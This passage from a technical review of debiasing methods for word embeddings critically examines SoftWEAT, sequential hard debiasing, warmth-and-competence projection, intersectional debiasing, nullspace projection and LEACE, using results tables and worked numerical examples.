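Before debiasing, the bias levels for religion were 0.77 in GloVe, 0.60 in fastText and 0.47 in word2vec. A larger shift, set by a higher λ, can leave more bias. In fastText, raising λ from 0.4 to 1 roughly doubled the remaining bias, because moving a group away from one set of attributes can bring it closer to another. Schlender and Spanakis found the same pattern for religion in word2vec, where the WEAT score was lowest at λ = 0.6.

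With λ = 1, SoftWEAT beat conceptors in seven of the nine rows and tied in one. But SoftWEAT chooses its shifts by their effect on WEAT scores, so a comparison on WEAT favours it. In the independent comparison by Schlender and Spanakis, which covered only religion, conceptors did better than SoftWEAT on all three measures.

The benchmark scores for GloVe show how much information about word meaning was lost with each method. All but the last row are correlations with human similarity ratings, multiplied by 100.

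| Benchmark | Original | HardWEAT | SoftWEAT, λ = 0.2 | SoftWEAT, λ = 1 | Conceptors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RG65 | 76.03 | 63.42 | 75.68 | 71.42 | 68.73 |
| WordSim | 73.80 | 69.73 | 74.00 | 70.34 | 73.48 |
| Rare words | 46.15 | 46.09 | 46.15 | 45.94 | 52.45 |
| MEN | 80.13 | 77.52 | 80.34 | 78.74 | 79.99 |
| MTurk | 71.51 | 69.78 | 71.25 | 68.64 | 68.24 |
| SimLex | 40.88 | 40.44 | 41.46 | 42.18 | 47.36 |
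| SimVerb | 28.74 | 28.74 | 28.90 | 29.78 | 36.78 |
| Google analogies | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

HardWEAT lowered the RG65 score by more than 12 points but left the SimVerb score unchanged, probably because it scatters only the group words. Several of the 65 pairs in RG65 contain words such as "boy" and "brother", while SimVerb contains only verbs. The nearly unchanged scores elsewhere therefore do not show that the group words kept their meaning.

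Popović and colleagues also tested the vectors in a sentiment classifier for film reviews. They added a random word related to Christianity or Islam to the end of each test sentence and measured how much the predicted sentiment changed. With the original vectors, neither religion's words consistently led to more positive predictions, but the added words made the predictions vary widely. SoftWEAT with λ = 0.1 cut this variance by a factor of about 5.5 in GloVe. Conceptors reduced it in word2vec but not in GloVe.

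### Six categories in sequence at the Financial Conduct Authority

The largest test of sequential removal comes from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. Dwyer and colleagues applied hard debiasing for six characteristics: gender, age, ethnicity, region, disability and socioeconomic background. Each step started from the output of the one before. They did not test religion, sexual orientation or gender identity.

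The experiments covered three static embeddings (GloVe, word2vec and one from the spaCy software library) and three context-dependent models (BERT, SBERT and GPT-2), all limited to the same 58,264 words. The context-dependent models are designed for words in sentences, but here they were used to produce vectors for single words. Their results are weak evidence about static embeddings, so the two kinds are better considered separately.

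The first test had 95 analogies, such as "man is to educated as woman is to what?" The researchers marked an answer as biased if it reflected a stereotype, incorrect if it made no sense, or both.

| Embedding | Biased, before | Biased, after | Incorrect, before | Incorrect, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Static** | | | | |
| GloVe | 17 | 33 | 33 | 66 |
| word2vec | 19 | 30 | 22 | 51 |
| spaCy | 24 | 37 | 26 | 53 |
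| **Context-dependent** | | | | |
| SBERT | 4 | 29 | 4 | 35 |
| BERT | 16 | 41 | 53 | 87 |
| GPT-2 | 5 | 27 | 88 | 90 |

Biased answers increased in every embedding, and incorrect answers about doubled in the static ones. GPT-2 gave so many incorrect answers before debiasing that its few biased answers are not a sign of fairness. By characteristic, the numbers of biased answers in all six embeddings together were:

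| Characteristic | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | 28 | 78 | +50 |
| Socioeconomic background | 19 | 54 | +35 |
| Ethnicity | 10 | 32 | +22 |
| Region | 8 | 17 | +9 |
| Age | 7 | 10 | +3 |
| Gender | 15 | 14 | −1 |

This second table mixes static and context-dependent embeddings, so it cannot show which characteristics got worse in the static ones. The two tables' totals also don't match, so small differences in either table are weak evidence.

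Dwyer and colleagues consider the increase a clear failure of debiasing. They noticed that one word often became the answer to many analogies. In spaCy, "unemployed" was the answer to 10 of the 15 analogies with "rich" and "poor", including "rich is to invest as poor is to what?" In GPT-2, "uncle" was the answer to every analogy with "man" and "woman".

Both words are in the researchers' own defining sets, which suggests an explanation. After hard debiasing, only defining words still have a bias component. Suppose "invest" becomes (0, 1, 0), "rich" becomes (−0.8, 0, 0.6) and "poor" becomes (0.8, 0, 0.6), with the bias direction first. The analogy then searches for the word nearest to

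invest − rich + poor = (1.6, 1, 0)

A neutral word has no first coordinate, so its cosine with this vector is at most 0.53. If "unemployed" is (0.8, 0, 0.6), its cosine is 0.68, even though it has nothing in common with "invest". Words from the defining sets therefore tend to have higher cosines than neutral words.

This could also explain why gender was the exception. An answer such as "uncle" may make no sense in an analogy, but it isn't a stereotype. The lists for disability and socioeconomic background contain words like "unfit", "weakness" and "deprived", which sound prejudiced in almost any analogy. If so, the test itself accounts for part of the increase in biased answers. The loss of sensible answers still affects any program that relies on analogies.

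The WEAT results look better. The next table gives the effect sizes in the static embeddings before and after debiasing. The second column shows whether the group and attribute lists share words.

| Test | Shared words? | GloVe | word2vec | spaCy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and health | No | −0.53 → −0.06 | −0.51 → −0.06 | −0.84 → −0.37 |
| Age and responsibility | Yes | 0.67 → 0.64 | 0.83 → 0.76 | 0.31 → −0.59 |
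| Disability and health | Yes | −1.75 → −1.95 | −1.77 → −1.96 | −1.58 → −1.84 |
| Disability and risk | No | 0.37 → 0.10 | 0.06 → 0.08 | −0.17 → 0.08 |
| Ethnicity and risk | No | 1.06 → −0.01 | 0.77 → 0.04 | −0.22 → 0.00 |
| Gender and seniority | No | −0.81 → 0.01 | −0.50 → −0.03 | −0.32 → −0.04 |
| Gender and work or family | No | −0.55 → −0.04 | −0.57 → −0.01 | −0.49 → 0.00 |
| Region and income | No | 0.19 → −0.21 | 0.14 → 0.14 | 0.33 → 0.00 |
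| Socioeconomic background and education | No | 0.87 → 0.17 | 1.06 → −0.07 | 0.62 → 0.02 |
| Socioeconomic background and wealth | Yes | 1.49 → 0.76 | 1.38 → 0.79 | 1.54 → 1.32 |

(The original prints the first spaCy figure for disability and health as "01.58", but its p-value of 1.00 implies a minus sign.)

Large effects remained only in the three tests with shared words, such as "healthy" and "unfit", which help to define both disability and health. Hard debiasing deliberately keeps such words apart, so these tests cannot come out near zero. In the other seven tests, debiasing removed most of any large effects, even after six removals in a row.

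Dwyer and colleagues also report no significant link between men and work or between women and family, and contrast this with the original WEAT study. They appear to have misread their own results. Their test was one-sided and gave p-values above 0.99 for all three static embeddings, which indicates a strong effect in the other direction. Their published word pairs list the female word first, so a negative effect size means that female words were further from work words than male words were, which is the expected stereotype. The same applies to gender and seniority in GloVe and word2vec.

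WEAT results were mixed in the context-dependent models. Debiasing lowered SBERT's effect size for socioeconomic background and education from 1.06 to 0.21, but raised it for age and responsibility from 0.91 to 1.11. Average direct bias fell close to zero in the static embeddings, as expected from projection, but stayed high in BERT and GPT-2 and sometimes increased.

GPT-2 was also the only embedding in which any bias direction explained more than 40% of the variance in its word pairs, but this did not mean that the directions captured bias well. "Quartered" was near one end of all six directions, and words such as "excavators" and "excuses" were near the other. The six directions must have been almost the same, and they had no visible connection with any social group.

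Finally, the researchers repeated Gonen and Goldberg's classification test for every characteristic, using a nearest-neighbour classifier to predict each word's original bias from its debiased vector. The classifier was 92% accurate for gender in GloVe and more than 77% accurate for every characteristic in every embedding, compared with about 50% for guessing.

This result shows that much related information remains in the vectors after six directions are removed, but not that the information is social bias. The classifier also exceeded 77% accuracy in GPT-2, where the supposed gender direction had "fortunately" at one end and "excavator" at the other. Repeating the test with a random direction would show how much of that accuracy any direction would produce.

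Dwyer and colleagues tried only one of the 720 possible orders for removing the six characteristics, and they acknowledge that another order might have given different results. They also measured the embeddings only before the first removal and after the last, so readers can't tell whether the damage to the analogies built up over the six steps or came mostly from one badly defined direction, such as the one for disability.

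## Stereotype dimensions shared by all groups, and groups defined by two categories

The methods described so far need word lists for particular groups, and each added category requires another list and removes another part of the embedding. Omrani and colleagues proposed that if stereotypes about different groups vary along the same few dimensions, removing those dimensions could weaken many biases together, even for groups that lack a good word list.

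### Warmth and competence

The dimensions come from the Stereotype Content Model, which the psychologist Susan Fiske and colleagues published in 2002. In this model, people judge a social group mainly by whether its members seem to mean well (warmth) and seem able to act on their intentions (competence). A stereotype can be favourable on one dimension and unfavourable on the other. For example, Americans tend to see old people as warm but not very competent, and rich people as competent but cold. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) explains that groups seen as neither warm nor competent attract contempt and are more often targets of harassment and neglect.

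Omrani and colleagues took their words from published dictionaries of stereotypes, which contain 14,449 words according to *The Elephant in the Room* (Guo, Gao and colleagues, 2025). They reduced these to 15 antonym pairs per dimension. The warmth pairs include "honest" and "dishonest", "sociable" and "unsociable", and "genuine" and "fake". The competence pairs include "smart" and "stupid", "able" and "unable", and "dominant" and "submissive". With these pairs as defining sets, principal component analysis of their differences gives one direction for warmth and one for competence, and the usual projection methods remove both.

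An example with invented vectors shows how this could reduce gender bias without using any gendered words. Their coordinates stand for warmth, competence and everything else. Let "man" be (0.1, 0.4, −0.4), "woman" (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) and "engineer" (0, 0.6, −0.3).

| Dot product with "engineer" | man | woman | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.36 | −0.06 | 0.42 |
| Without warmth and competence | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0.24 |

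The gap shrinks because "man" and "engineer" both had high competence. The remaining 0.24 comes from other things the two words share, which the method does not change. The method can therefore weaken a stereotype only to the extent that the stereotype concerns warmth or competence. For example, Guo and colleagues mention the belief that Asian Americans are good at maths, which is about competence, and the belief that African Americans are athletic, which mostly isn't.

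Guo and colleagues studied the mechanism in language models, where debiasing works by further training instead of projection. They found that debiasing moves neutral words, such as occupations, to new positions in the space of warmth and competence, which indirectly weakens their links with group words, much as in the example.

The warmth and competence directions may be less distinct than the theory suggests. In 18 of the 30 pairs, the words differ only by a negative prefix, as in "loyal" and "disloyal" or "capable" and "incapable". Both directions could therefore contain negation and general approval as well as warmth or competence. Omrani and colleagues describe the dimensions as orthogonal but do not report the angle between the directions in their vectors.

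### The experiment on gender, race and age

Omrani and colleagues trained word2vec vectors on Wikipedia text and compared warmth and competence with word pairs for each category. They used 22 pairs such as "he" and "she" for gender, and pairs of first names for race and age. They drew eight pairs at random from the relevant list for each of 30 runs and averaged the results. In the table, "own" means pairs from the category being tested, and "W+C" means warmth and competence.

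| Method and pairs | ECT, gender | ECT, race | ECT, age | EQT, gender | EQT, race | EQT, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.042 | 0.052 |
| Subtraction, own | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| Subtraction, W+C | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.072 | 0.036 | 0.041 |
| Linear projection, own | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.081 | 0.051 | 0.062 |
| Linear projection, W+C | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.073 | 0.044 | 0.051 |
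| Partial projection, own | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.063 |
| Partial projection, W+C | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.049 | 0.056 | 0.047 |

Hard debiasing for gender gave an ECT of 0.92 and an EQT of 0.056. Partial projection with the pairs for all three categories gave an ECT of 0.99 for each category.

Omrani and colleagues conclude that warmth and competence capture gender, race and age bias about as well as the categories' own pairs. The partial projection scores for ECT support this, but the linear projection scores do not. Linear projection along warmth and competence raised ECT for age from 0.30 to only 0.34, while projection along the age pairs raised it to 0.60. Based on 95% confidence intervals, the researchers report that warmth and competence did at least as well as each category's own pairs under linear projection, which is hard to reconcile with the age scores. The intervals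 also mean little for age, because the age list has only eight pairs, so all 30 samples were identical unless the program could draw the same pair twice.

Linear projection removes the warmth and competence components completely, so it should have worked at least as well as partial projection if those components carried most of the bias. The difference may come from a constant in the formula for partial projection. As Omrani and colleagues print it, the formula adds μ, the average vector of the defining words, to every word's vector. Adding the same vector to every word can raise ECT without removing any bias.

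Take "he" as (−1, 0, 0), "she" as (1, 0, 0), "engineer" as (−1, 1, 0) and "nurse" as (1, 3, 0), and add (0, 0, 5) to all four. These are the cosines:

| | he, before | she, before | he, after | she, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| nurse | −0.32 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Before the shift, the two pronouns rank the occupations in opposite orders, so ECT is −1. After it, both rank "engineer" first and ECT is 1, although the differences between the vectors have not changed. A shift does not always raise ECT, since subtraction also moves all words equally and it lowered ECT for race. But if the researchers' code follows the printed formula, the constant could account for much of the rise to 0.95 and above. Applying the shift without any projection would show whether it does.

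Removing the gender direction by linear projection left ECT for gender at 0.82, whereas Dev and Phillips had raised it almost to 1 with the same operation. One possible cause is that the program centered its input automatically. Centering spoils the bias direction when the input is plain differences between paired words, as it was here, rather than half-vectors. If this happened, the directions for warmth and competence would be wrong too, and the experiment would provide little evidence for or against the theory.

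The EQT results provide no clearer support. With partial projection along warmth and competence, EQT rose for race but fell for gender and age, and a lower EQT would mean more biased analogies.

### More groups in the 2023 version

The 2023 paper repeats these results and adds a test on the published Google News vectors, with three more comparisons. The table gives ECT after partial projection.

| Pairs removed | Gender | Black | Asian | Hispanic | Age | Fat and thin |
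|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group's own | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Warmth and competence | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

Warmth and competence matched or beat the groups' own pairs for every category except gender, where they scored 0.01 lower. Omrani and colleagues do not give the scores before debiasing, so a score of 0.91 could be a large improvement or none at all. The near-perfect scores for race and age did not carry over to these vectors. Partial projection with age pairs scored 0.96 in the Wikipedia vectors but only 0.51 here.

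The paper covers religion only in BERT, a context-dependent model, and neither version tests sexual orientation. On one benchmark of paired sentences, where 50 is neutral, further training with warmth and competence words improved BERT's score for religion from 67.6 to 60.2 but worsened its score for race from 60.4 to 68.6. These figures do not measure projection's effect on religious bias in static vectors.

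### The cost of each added category

Omrani and colleagues also measured how partial projection affected standard benchmarks as they added categories:

| Benchmark | Original | Gender | Gender and race | Gender, race and age | Warmth and competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google analogies | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| MSR analogies | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| WordSim | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
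| RG65 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.33 |

Removing each additional category lowered every score. Removing all three reduced accuracy on Google analogies by 36% relative to the original, and removing warmth and competence reduced it by 26%. Removing warmth and competence lowered scores more than removing gender alone on all four benchmarks, most clearly on WordSim, where removing gender had little effect.

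Removing warmth and competence may lower accuracy less than removing three categories simply because it removes fewer directions. Google accuracy falls by 0.05 per direction for warmth and competence, and by an average of 0.047 per category for the three categories. The practical advantage of using warmth and competence is that the loss stays the same however many groups a user wants to protect. The 2022 paper concludes that the method works "without lowering word embedding quality", and the 2023 paper mentions improvements in quality, but their own benchmark scores contradict both statements.

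### Ordinary meaning and other cultures

People use words such as "honest" and "skilled" mostly to describe individuals, products and work, not to stereotype groups. Removing warmth and competence from the whole vocabulary makes "honest" more similar to "dishonest" and "reliable" more similar to "unreliable". Search engines and programs that sort customer reviews need these distinctions. Removing gender by projection similarly removes part of the meaning of words such as "grandmother", but far more words express praise or blame than gender.

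Some pairs also have meanings unrelated to character. "Warm" and "cold" describe temperature, "secure" and "insecure" describe computer networks, and "criminal" and "innocent" are legal terms. The analogy and similarity benchmarks test few such words, so the loss may be larger than the table above shows.

*Task-Adaptive Debiasing with SCM for Sentiment Analysis* (2025) tests a different method, which trains a classifier to rely less on warmth and competence cues. This reduced disparities with little effect on accuracy when the cues were unrelated to the correct label, but tended to harm both accuracy and parity between groups when the cues were closely tied to it. Projection seems likely to have the same problem, because it removes the cues from every text regardless of the task.

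It is also unclear whether warmth and competence matter, or whether any set of antonyms would work. Omrani and colleagues did not try unrelated antonyms. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) studied a language model that predicts which human-rights violations a court case involves. They trained it to push 38 pairs of warmth and competence antonyms apart, then repeated the training with the same words paired at random as a control.

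The average gap in predictions between cases with and without ethnic-minority terms went from 0.119 to 0.117 with the real pairs and stayed at 0.121 with the random ones. Neither version made the model fairer. This result is weak evidence about static embeddings, because pushing antonyms apart is quite different from projecting them out. Shuffled pairs would still be an equally useful control for static embeddings.

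Researchers have reproduced the theory's two dimensions in several cultures, where people also rate outgroups lower on one or both. This supports the dimensions but not the English word pairs, because the dictionaries they come from were built around American stereotypes. Kocadag and colleagues add that collectivist societies judge social behaviour differently from individualist ones. A user working in another language would need new pairs, although two lists are still easier to write than one for every group.

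Two dimensions may also be too few. *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a rival model that adds beliefs, such as how conservative or progressive a group seems. This could matter for religion, because people can stereotype a religious group as backward-looking without seeing its members as cold or incompetent.

### People in two categories

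Some stereotypes apply to a combination of categories. Cheng and colleagues give the example of "hair weaves", which people associate with African-American women but not with African Americans or women in general. Scholars call the study of such overlaps intersectionality. According to *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023), the stereotypes of a group such as Black men combine stereotypes of Black people, stereotypes of men, and some elements unique to the group.

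Removing race and gender separately can miss what is unique to a group defined by both, such as Black women. In an invented example, the first coordinate stands for being a woman, the second for being Black, and the third for whatever is specific to Black women. A white man is (0, 0, 0), a white woman (1, 0, 0), a Black man (0, 1, 0) and a Black woman (1, 1, 1). The vector for "weave" is (0.1, 0.1, 0.9).

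| Dot product with "weave" | White man | White woman | Black man | Black woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gender and race removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

Gender and race bias are gone for white women and Black men, but the association with Black women is almost as strong as before.

The example assumes that the gender direction reflects white people and the race direction reflects men. Real embeddings seem to fit this assumption. *Unequal Representations* (2020) compared distances between words in GloVe and BERT and found that both represent women as implicitly white and Black people as implicitly male. Word lists can strengthen this tendency, as with Dev and Phillips's name lists for race, which have twice as many men's names as women's.

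*Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) used bias tests to compare the most privileged group with Black women in context-dependent models. Where the effects were significant, they were generally larger than those for race or gender alone.

Better word lists could solve part of the problem. Adding "latoya" and "jamal" to the gender pairs would bring in the difference (1, 0, 1), which has a nonzero third coordinate. But this requires lists of names for every combination of groups, and such lists are scarce. "Black woman" is two words, so most static embeddings have no vector for it.

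### JoSEC and combined groups

Cheng and colleagues designed JoSEC to avoid new lists. They treat each category as a context, by analogy with the distributional hypothesis about words. They hypothesize that the bias against a combined group lies where the subspaces of its categories intersect, so JoSEC removes the direction closest to all those subspaces.

This cannot work for the unique elements, because the resulting direction is always a combination of the categories' components. In the example, every combination of the gender and race directions has a third coordinate of zero, so "weave" would keep its third coordinate of 0.9. JoSEC would therefore not remove the kind of stereotype that Cheng and colleagues use to motivate it.

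Cheng and colleagues also computed a direction from first names of combined groups, such as "Aisha" for African-American women, and compared it with the direction JoSEC found. JoSEC's direction was more similar to the name-based direction than the gender or race subspace was, but most of the similarities were close to zero. They attribute the low similarities to the small lists of names. An equally good explanation is that much of the bias against combined groups lies outside the race and gender subspaces.

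The test of debiasing used names for men and women in three groups: African Americans, European Americans and Mexican Americans. The attributes came from a psychological study of stereotypes about these combinations of gender and ethnicity, and included "aggressive" and "dark-skinned". JoSEC gave the highest MAC, higher even than hard debiasing with the names of the combined groups. Adding or averaging the category subspaces gave a lower MAC than no debiasing. MAC measures bias, but it cannot show whether Black women's names ended up closer to those of other groups.

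Cheng and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect toxic comments with the original and the debiased vectors. They added up the differences in false positives and false negatives between groups, so a lower total means less bias. With JoSEC, the total fell from 1.27 to 1.22 for gender but rose from 0.64 to 0.66 for race and from 0.37 to 0.39 for religion. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that debiasing the vectors had little effect on the classifiers' bias.

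### Adding and joining vectors

In January 2026, Kocadag and colleagues applied warmth and competence projection to combinations of gender and race. They built a vector for each combination in two ways. Summation adds the vectors of the two words, so [1, 2] and [3, 4] give [4, 6]. Concatenation places them end to end, giving [1, 2, 3, 4]. Combining about 40 terms from each category produced more than 1,600 compound identities. Writing contrasting pairs for so many would have taken too long, so the researchers paired the identities at random and repeated the experiment three times.

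The experiments used subtraction, linear projection and partial projection on word2vec, GloVe and Numberbatch. The table averages results across the three methods and, for compounds, also across summation and concatenation.

| Embedding | ECT, race | ECT, gender | ECT, compound | EQT, race | EQT, gender | EQT, compound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.053 | 0.040 | 0.027 |
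| GloVe | 0.969 | 0.957 | 0.999 | 0.190 | 0.237 | 0.111 |
| Numberbatch | 0.920 | 0.883 | 0.998 | 0.130 | 0.106 | 0.127 |

Kocadag and colleagues changed the ECT to compare how identities rank by warmth and competence words before and after debiasing, so these scores do not measure bias. A score near 1 means that debiasing hardly changed the order, and unchanged vectors would score exactly 1. If some identities ranked as less warm or less competent than others at the start, they still did at the end. The researchers recommend partial projection as a safe default because it preserves this order best, but that could equally mean it removed the least bias.

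The paper uses EQT to measure retained analogies but reports no scores for the original vectors, so the results don't show how much debiasing changed them. Summation and concatenation performed almost identically. A summary table gives mean EQT scores of 0.103 for summation and 0.089 for concatenation, but the detailed results for summation average 0.087.

The compound vectors also lack the unique elements that make combined groups worth studying. In the earlier example, adding the vectors for "woman" and "Black" gives (1, 1, 0). Because the third coordinate is 0, the dot product with "weave" is 0.2 instead of 1.1. Concatenation has the same limitation because it only stores the two original vectors side by side. With linear projection, debiasing the sum gives the same result as debiasing each word's vector and then adding them.

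First names would make a better test, because the vector for "latoya" comes from text about people who are mostly both Black and female. After projection, researchers could check whether words for a stereotype specific to Black women are still closer to such names than to the names of white women and Black men.

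## What group information survives projection

After hard debiasing, "nurse" is as close to "he" as to "she", but it still lies near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which people also associate with women. Gonen and Goldberg concluded from such cases that debiasing mostly hides gender bias instead of removing it.

### Why the neighbours stay

Projection affects the similarity between two neutral words much less than their similarity to "he" or "she". For unit vectors w and v and a bias direction g, the new dot product is

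w′·v′ = w·v − (w·g)(v·g)

Suppose the unit vectors for "nurse" and "receptionist" have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and a gender component of 0.3 each. Projection subtracts 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 from their dot product, leaving 0.41, or a cosine of 0.45 once the vectors are rescaled to unit length. The two words remain close. Projection makes a large relative difference only to pairs with little else in common, such as "receptionist" and "softball".

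### The recovery experiments

Gonen and Goldberg ran their clustering, neighbour and classification tests on hard-debiased word2vec vectors and on GN-GloVe, the version of GloVe that stores gender in a separate coordinate. They took the 50,000 most frequent words and excluded capitalised words, very long words and the words that each method lists as gendered. This left 26,189 words for hard debiasing and 47,698 for GN-GloVe.

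| Test | Hard debiasing: before | Hard debiasing: after | GN-GloVe: before | GN-GloVe: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the cluster matching their former gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Words classified correctly | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation between neighbours and original bias | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| The same correlation for professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

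These figures are far above chance, but the first two rows cover only strongly gendered words. The clustering used the 1,000 most biased words, less than 4% of the vocabulary for hard debiasing, and the classifier used the top 5,000. The words with the strongest female bias included "mums", "bra" and "breastfeeding", which are female by meaning and should have been on the exclusion list. Recovering their gender does not mean that debiasing failed. But the sample also contained stereotyped words such as "watercolors" and "diets", so these omissions are unlikely to explain the whole result.

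Gonen and Goldberg also ran three WEAT tests with first names. After hard debiasing, male and female names still differed significantly in their associations with career and family (p = 0), maths and arts (p = 0.00016), and science and arts (p = 0.0467). They give no effect sizes, so the tests don't show how much the associations weakened. In 2026, Kresin and colleagues likewise found that WEAT scores persisted after direct bias had almost vanished.

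*Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (2021) repeated the classification test on more embeddings. Classifiers recovered almost all of the words' original gender labels from hard-debiased GloVe and GN-GloVe. They also recovered the labels easily from RAN-GloVe, although it was designed to reduce biased closeness between words. A non-linear classifier recovered only 75% of the labels from the best-performing embedding.

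*The SAME score* argues that these experiments are not evidence against cosine-based measures of bias. The neighbour test supports this in one respect, since it also relies on similarity between vectors. The problem is that direct bias compares neutral words only with gendered ones.

### When projection is equivalent to unbiased text

Ethayarajh and colleagues defended projection with a proof. GloVe and skip-gram implicitly work from a table M, where M(w, x) measures how often the words w and x occur together. They learn word vectors and context vectors whose dot products approximate M. A word w is unbiased if M(w, x) = M(w, y) for every chosen pair (x, y).

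The proof has three steps, where x_c and y_c are the context vectors of x and y:

1. If the vectors reproduce the table exactly, M(w, x) = w·x_c. The word w is then unbiased when w·(x_c − y_c) = 0.
2. If each context vector is the word vector multiplied by the same constant λ, this condition becomes λ w·(x − y) = 0.
3. Projection removes from w its components along all the differences x − y, so the condition holds for every pair.

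Under these conditions, projection gives the same result as training on text in which each neutral word has an equal association with both words of every pair. The equivalence also requires two choices that hard debiasing usually breaks:

- **Original lengths.** The vectors must not be scaled to unit length before debiasing. Projection on scaled vectors makes a word's cosines with x and y equal, but the table depends on dot products.
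- **The whole span.** The bias subspace must contain the differences of all the pairs. Removing only the leading principal component leaves part of most differences in place.

Even then, projection guarantees equal association only for the chosen pairs. Removing the difference between "man" and "woman" does not guarantee that a word will be equally associated with "policeman" and "policewoman", because the difference vectors of the two pairs may not be parallel. The proof also works for three groups if every two words within a set, such as "church" and "mosque", count as a separate pair.

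The theorem does not contradict Gonen and Goldberg's results. Text that is unbiased in this sense could still mention nurses and receptionists in similar contexts, so their vectors would still be close. The proof shows that projection can remove an association with the chosen words, but a résumé classifier could still discriminate without using those words.

Adding more pairs has limited benefit. In *Null it out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues removed ten directions, one for each of ten standard gender pairs. A linear classifier could still tell words that had leaned male from those that had leaned female with 80.7% accuracy. Their vectors did not meet the theorem's conditions exactly, but the result is good evidence that much of the remaining information lies outside the directions defined by the usual pairs.

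### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel and colleagues proposed finding the directions with classifiers instead of word pairs. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, works as follows:

1. Label a large set of word vectors by group.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the labels. With two groups, it relies on a single direction, u.
3. Remove that direction from every vector by subtracting (x·u)u, with u at unit length.
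4. Train a new classifier on the results and repeat, until no linear classifier does better than guessing the most common group.

Step 3 moves every vector into the classifier's nullspace, which is the set of vectors that score zero. With k groups, the classifier has one direction per group, so each round can remove up to k directions.

The method needs a group label for every training vector, but people do not have to assign the labels by hand. For GloVe, Ravfogel and colleagues used the direction from "he" to "she" to pick the 7,500 most male words, the 7,500 most female words and 7,500 neutral ones. A poor starting pair would therefore still give poor labels. They ran 35 rounds, with these results:

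| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 100% | 49.3% |
| Small neural network | not reported | 85.0% |
| Overlap between clusters and gender (V-measure) | 100% | 0.31% |
| Correlation between professions' neighbours and original bias | 0.852 | 0.734 |

After Ravfogel and colleagues applied their projection, the clusters of male and female words disappeared, which hard debiasing had not achieved, and the three WEAT tests with names were no longer significant. But the neighbour correlation fell only moderately. They point out that "chemist" may remain close to other science words, which count as male because of their original vectors, so the remaining correlation doesn't necessarily mean that "chemist" is still biased.

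After ten rounds, a linear classifier was 54.4% accurate, compared with 80.7% after removing the ten hand-picked directions. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that classifiers find subtle traces of gender that people would not think of. But the comparison may be uneven, because ten rounds could have removed up to 30 directions if each round used their three-group classifier.

Many of the 35 rounds may also be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection, along the difference between the average male and average female vectors, kept linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well and changed the rest of the space less. The repeated method gave better WEAT scores, but most of its effects came after linear classifiers had already failed. The extra rounds may change the vectors in ways that have little to do with gender.

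### LEACE

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) explains why one projection can be enough. It proves that linear classifiers can predict the groups no better than a constant guess if and only if all groups have the same mean vector. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's mean, so if the means are equal, every group gets the same average score. The result holds for the expected value of any convex loss, including those commonly used for training.

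LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the means equal while moving the vectors as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance. The general formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all the vectors. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. P projects onto the directions in which the rescaled group means differ. For two groups whose means differ by δ, and vectors with an invertible covariance matrix Σ, this simplifies to

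r(x) = x − δ [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The vectors in the next example are invented. The first coordinate represents gender (positive for female), and the second runs from athletic (negative) to caring (positive).

| Word | Label | Original | Gender direction removed | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | female | (1, 3) | (0, 3) | (0, 2) |
| dancer | female | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, −2) |
| paramedic | male | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
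| boxer | male | (−1, −2) | (0, −2) | (0, −1) |
| *Female mean* | | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| *Male mean* | | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |

Ordinary projection removes the gender coordinate, but the female words are still more caring on average, and a classifier can use that difference. LEACE also removes the average caring associated with being female. It applies the same correction to "dancer", which was not a caring word, so "dancer" ends up more athletic than "boxer". If the surviving groups reflect topics as well as gender, LEACE changes the topics too.

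LEACE needs the same labels as iterative nullspace projection but doesn't require repeated training. For k groups it removes at most k − 1 dimensions, so for three religions it would remove at most two. In a test on 18 parts of speech in BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of iterative nullspace projection removed 360 and still left some linear information about part of speech.

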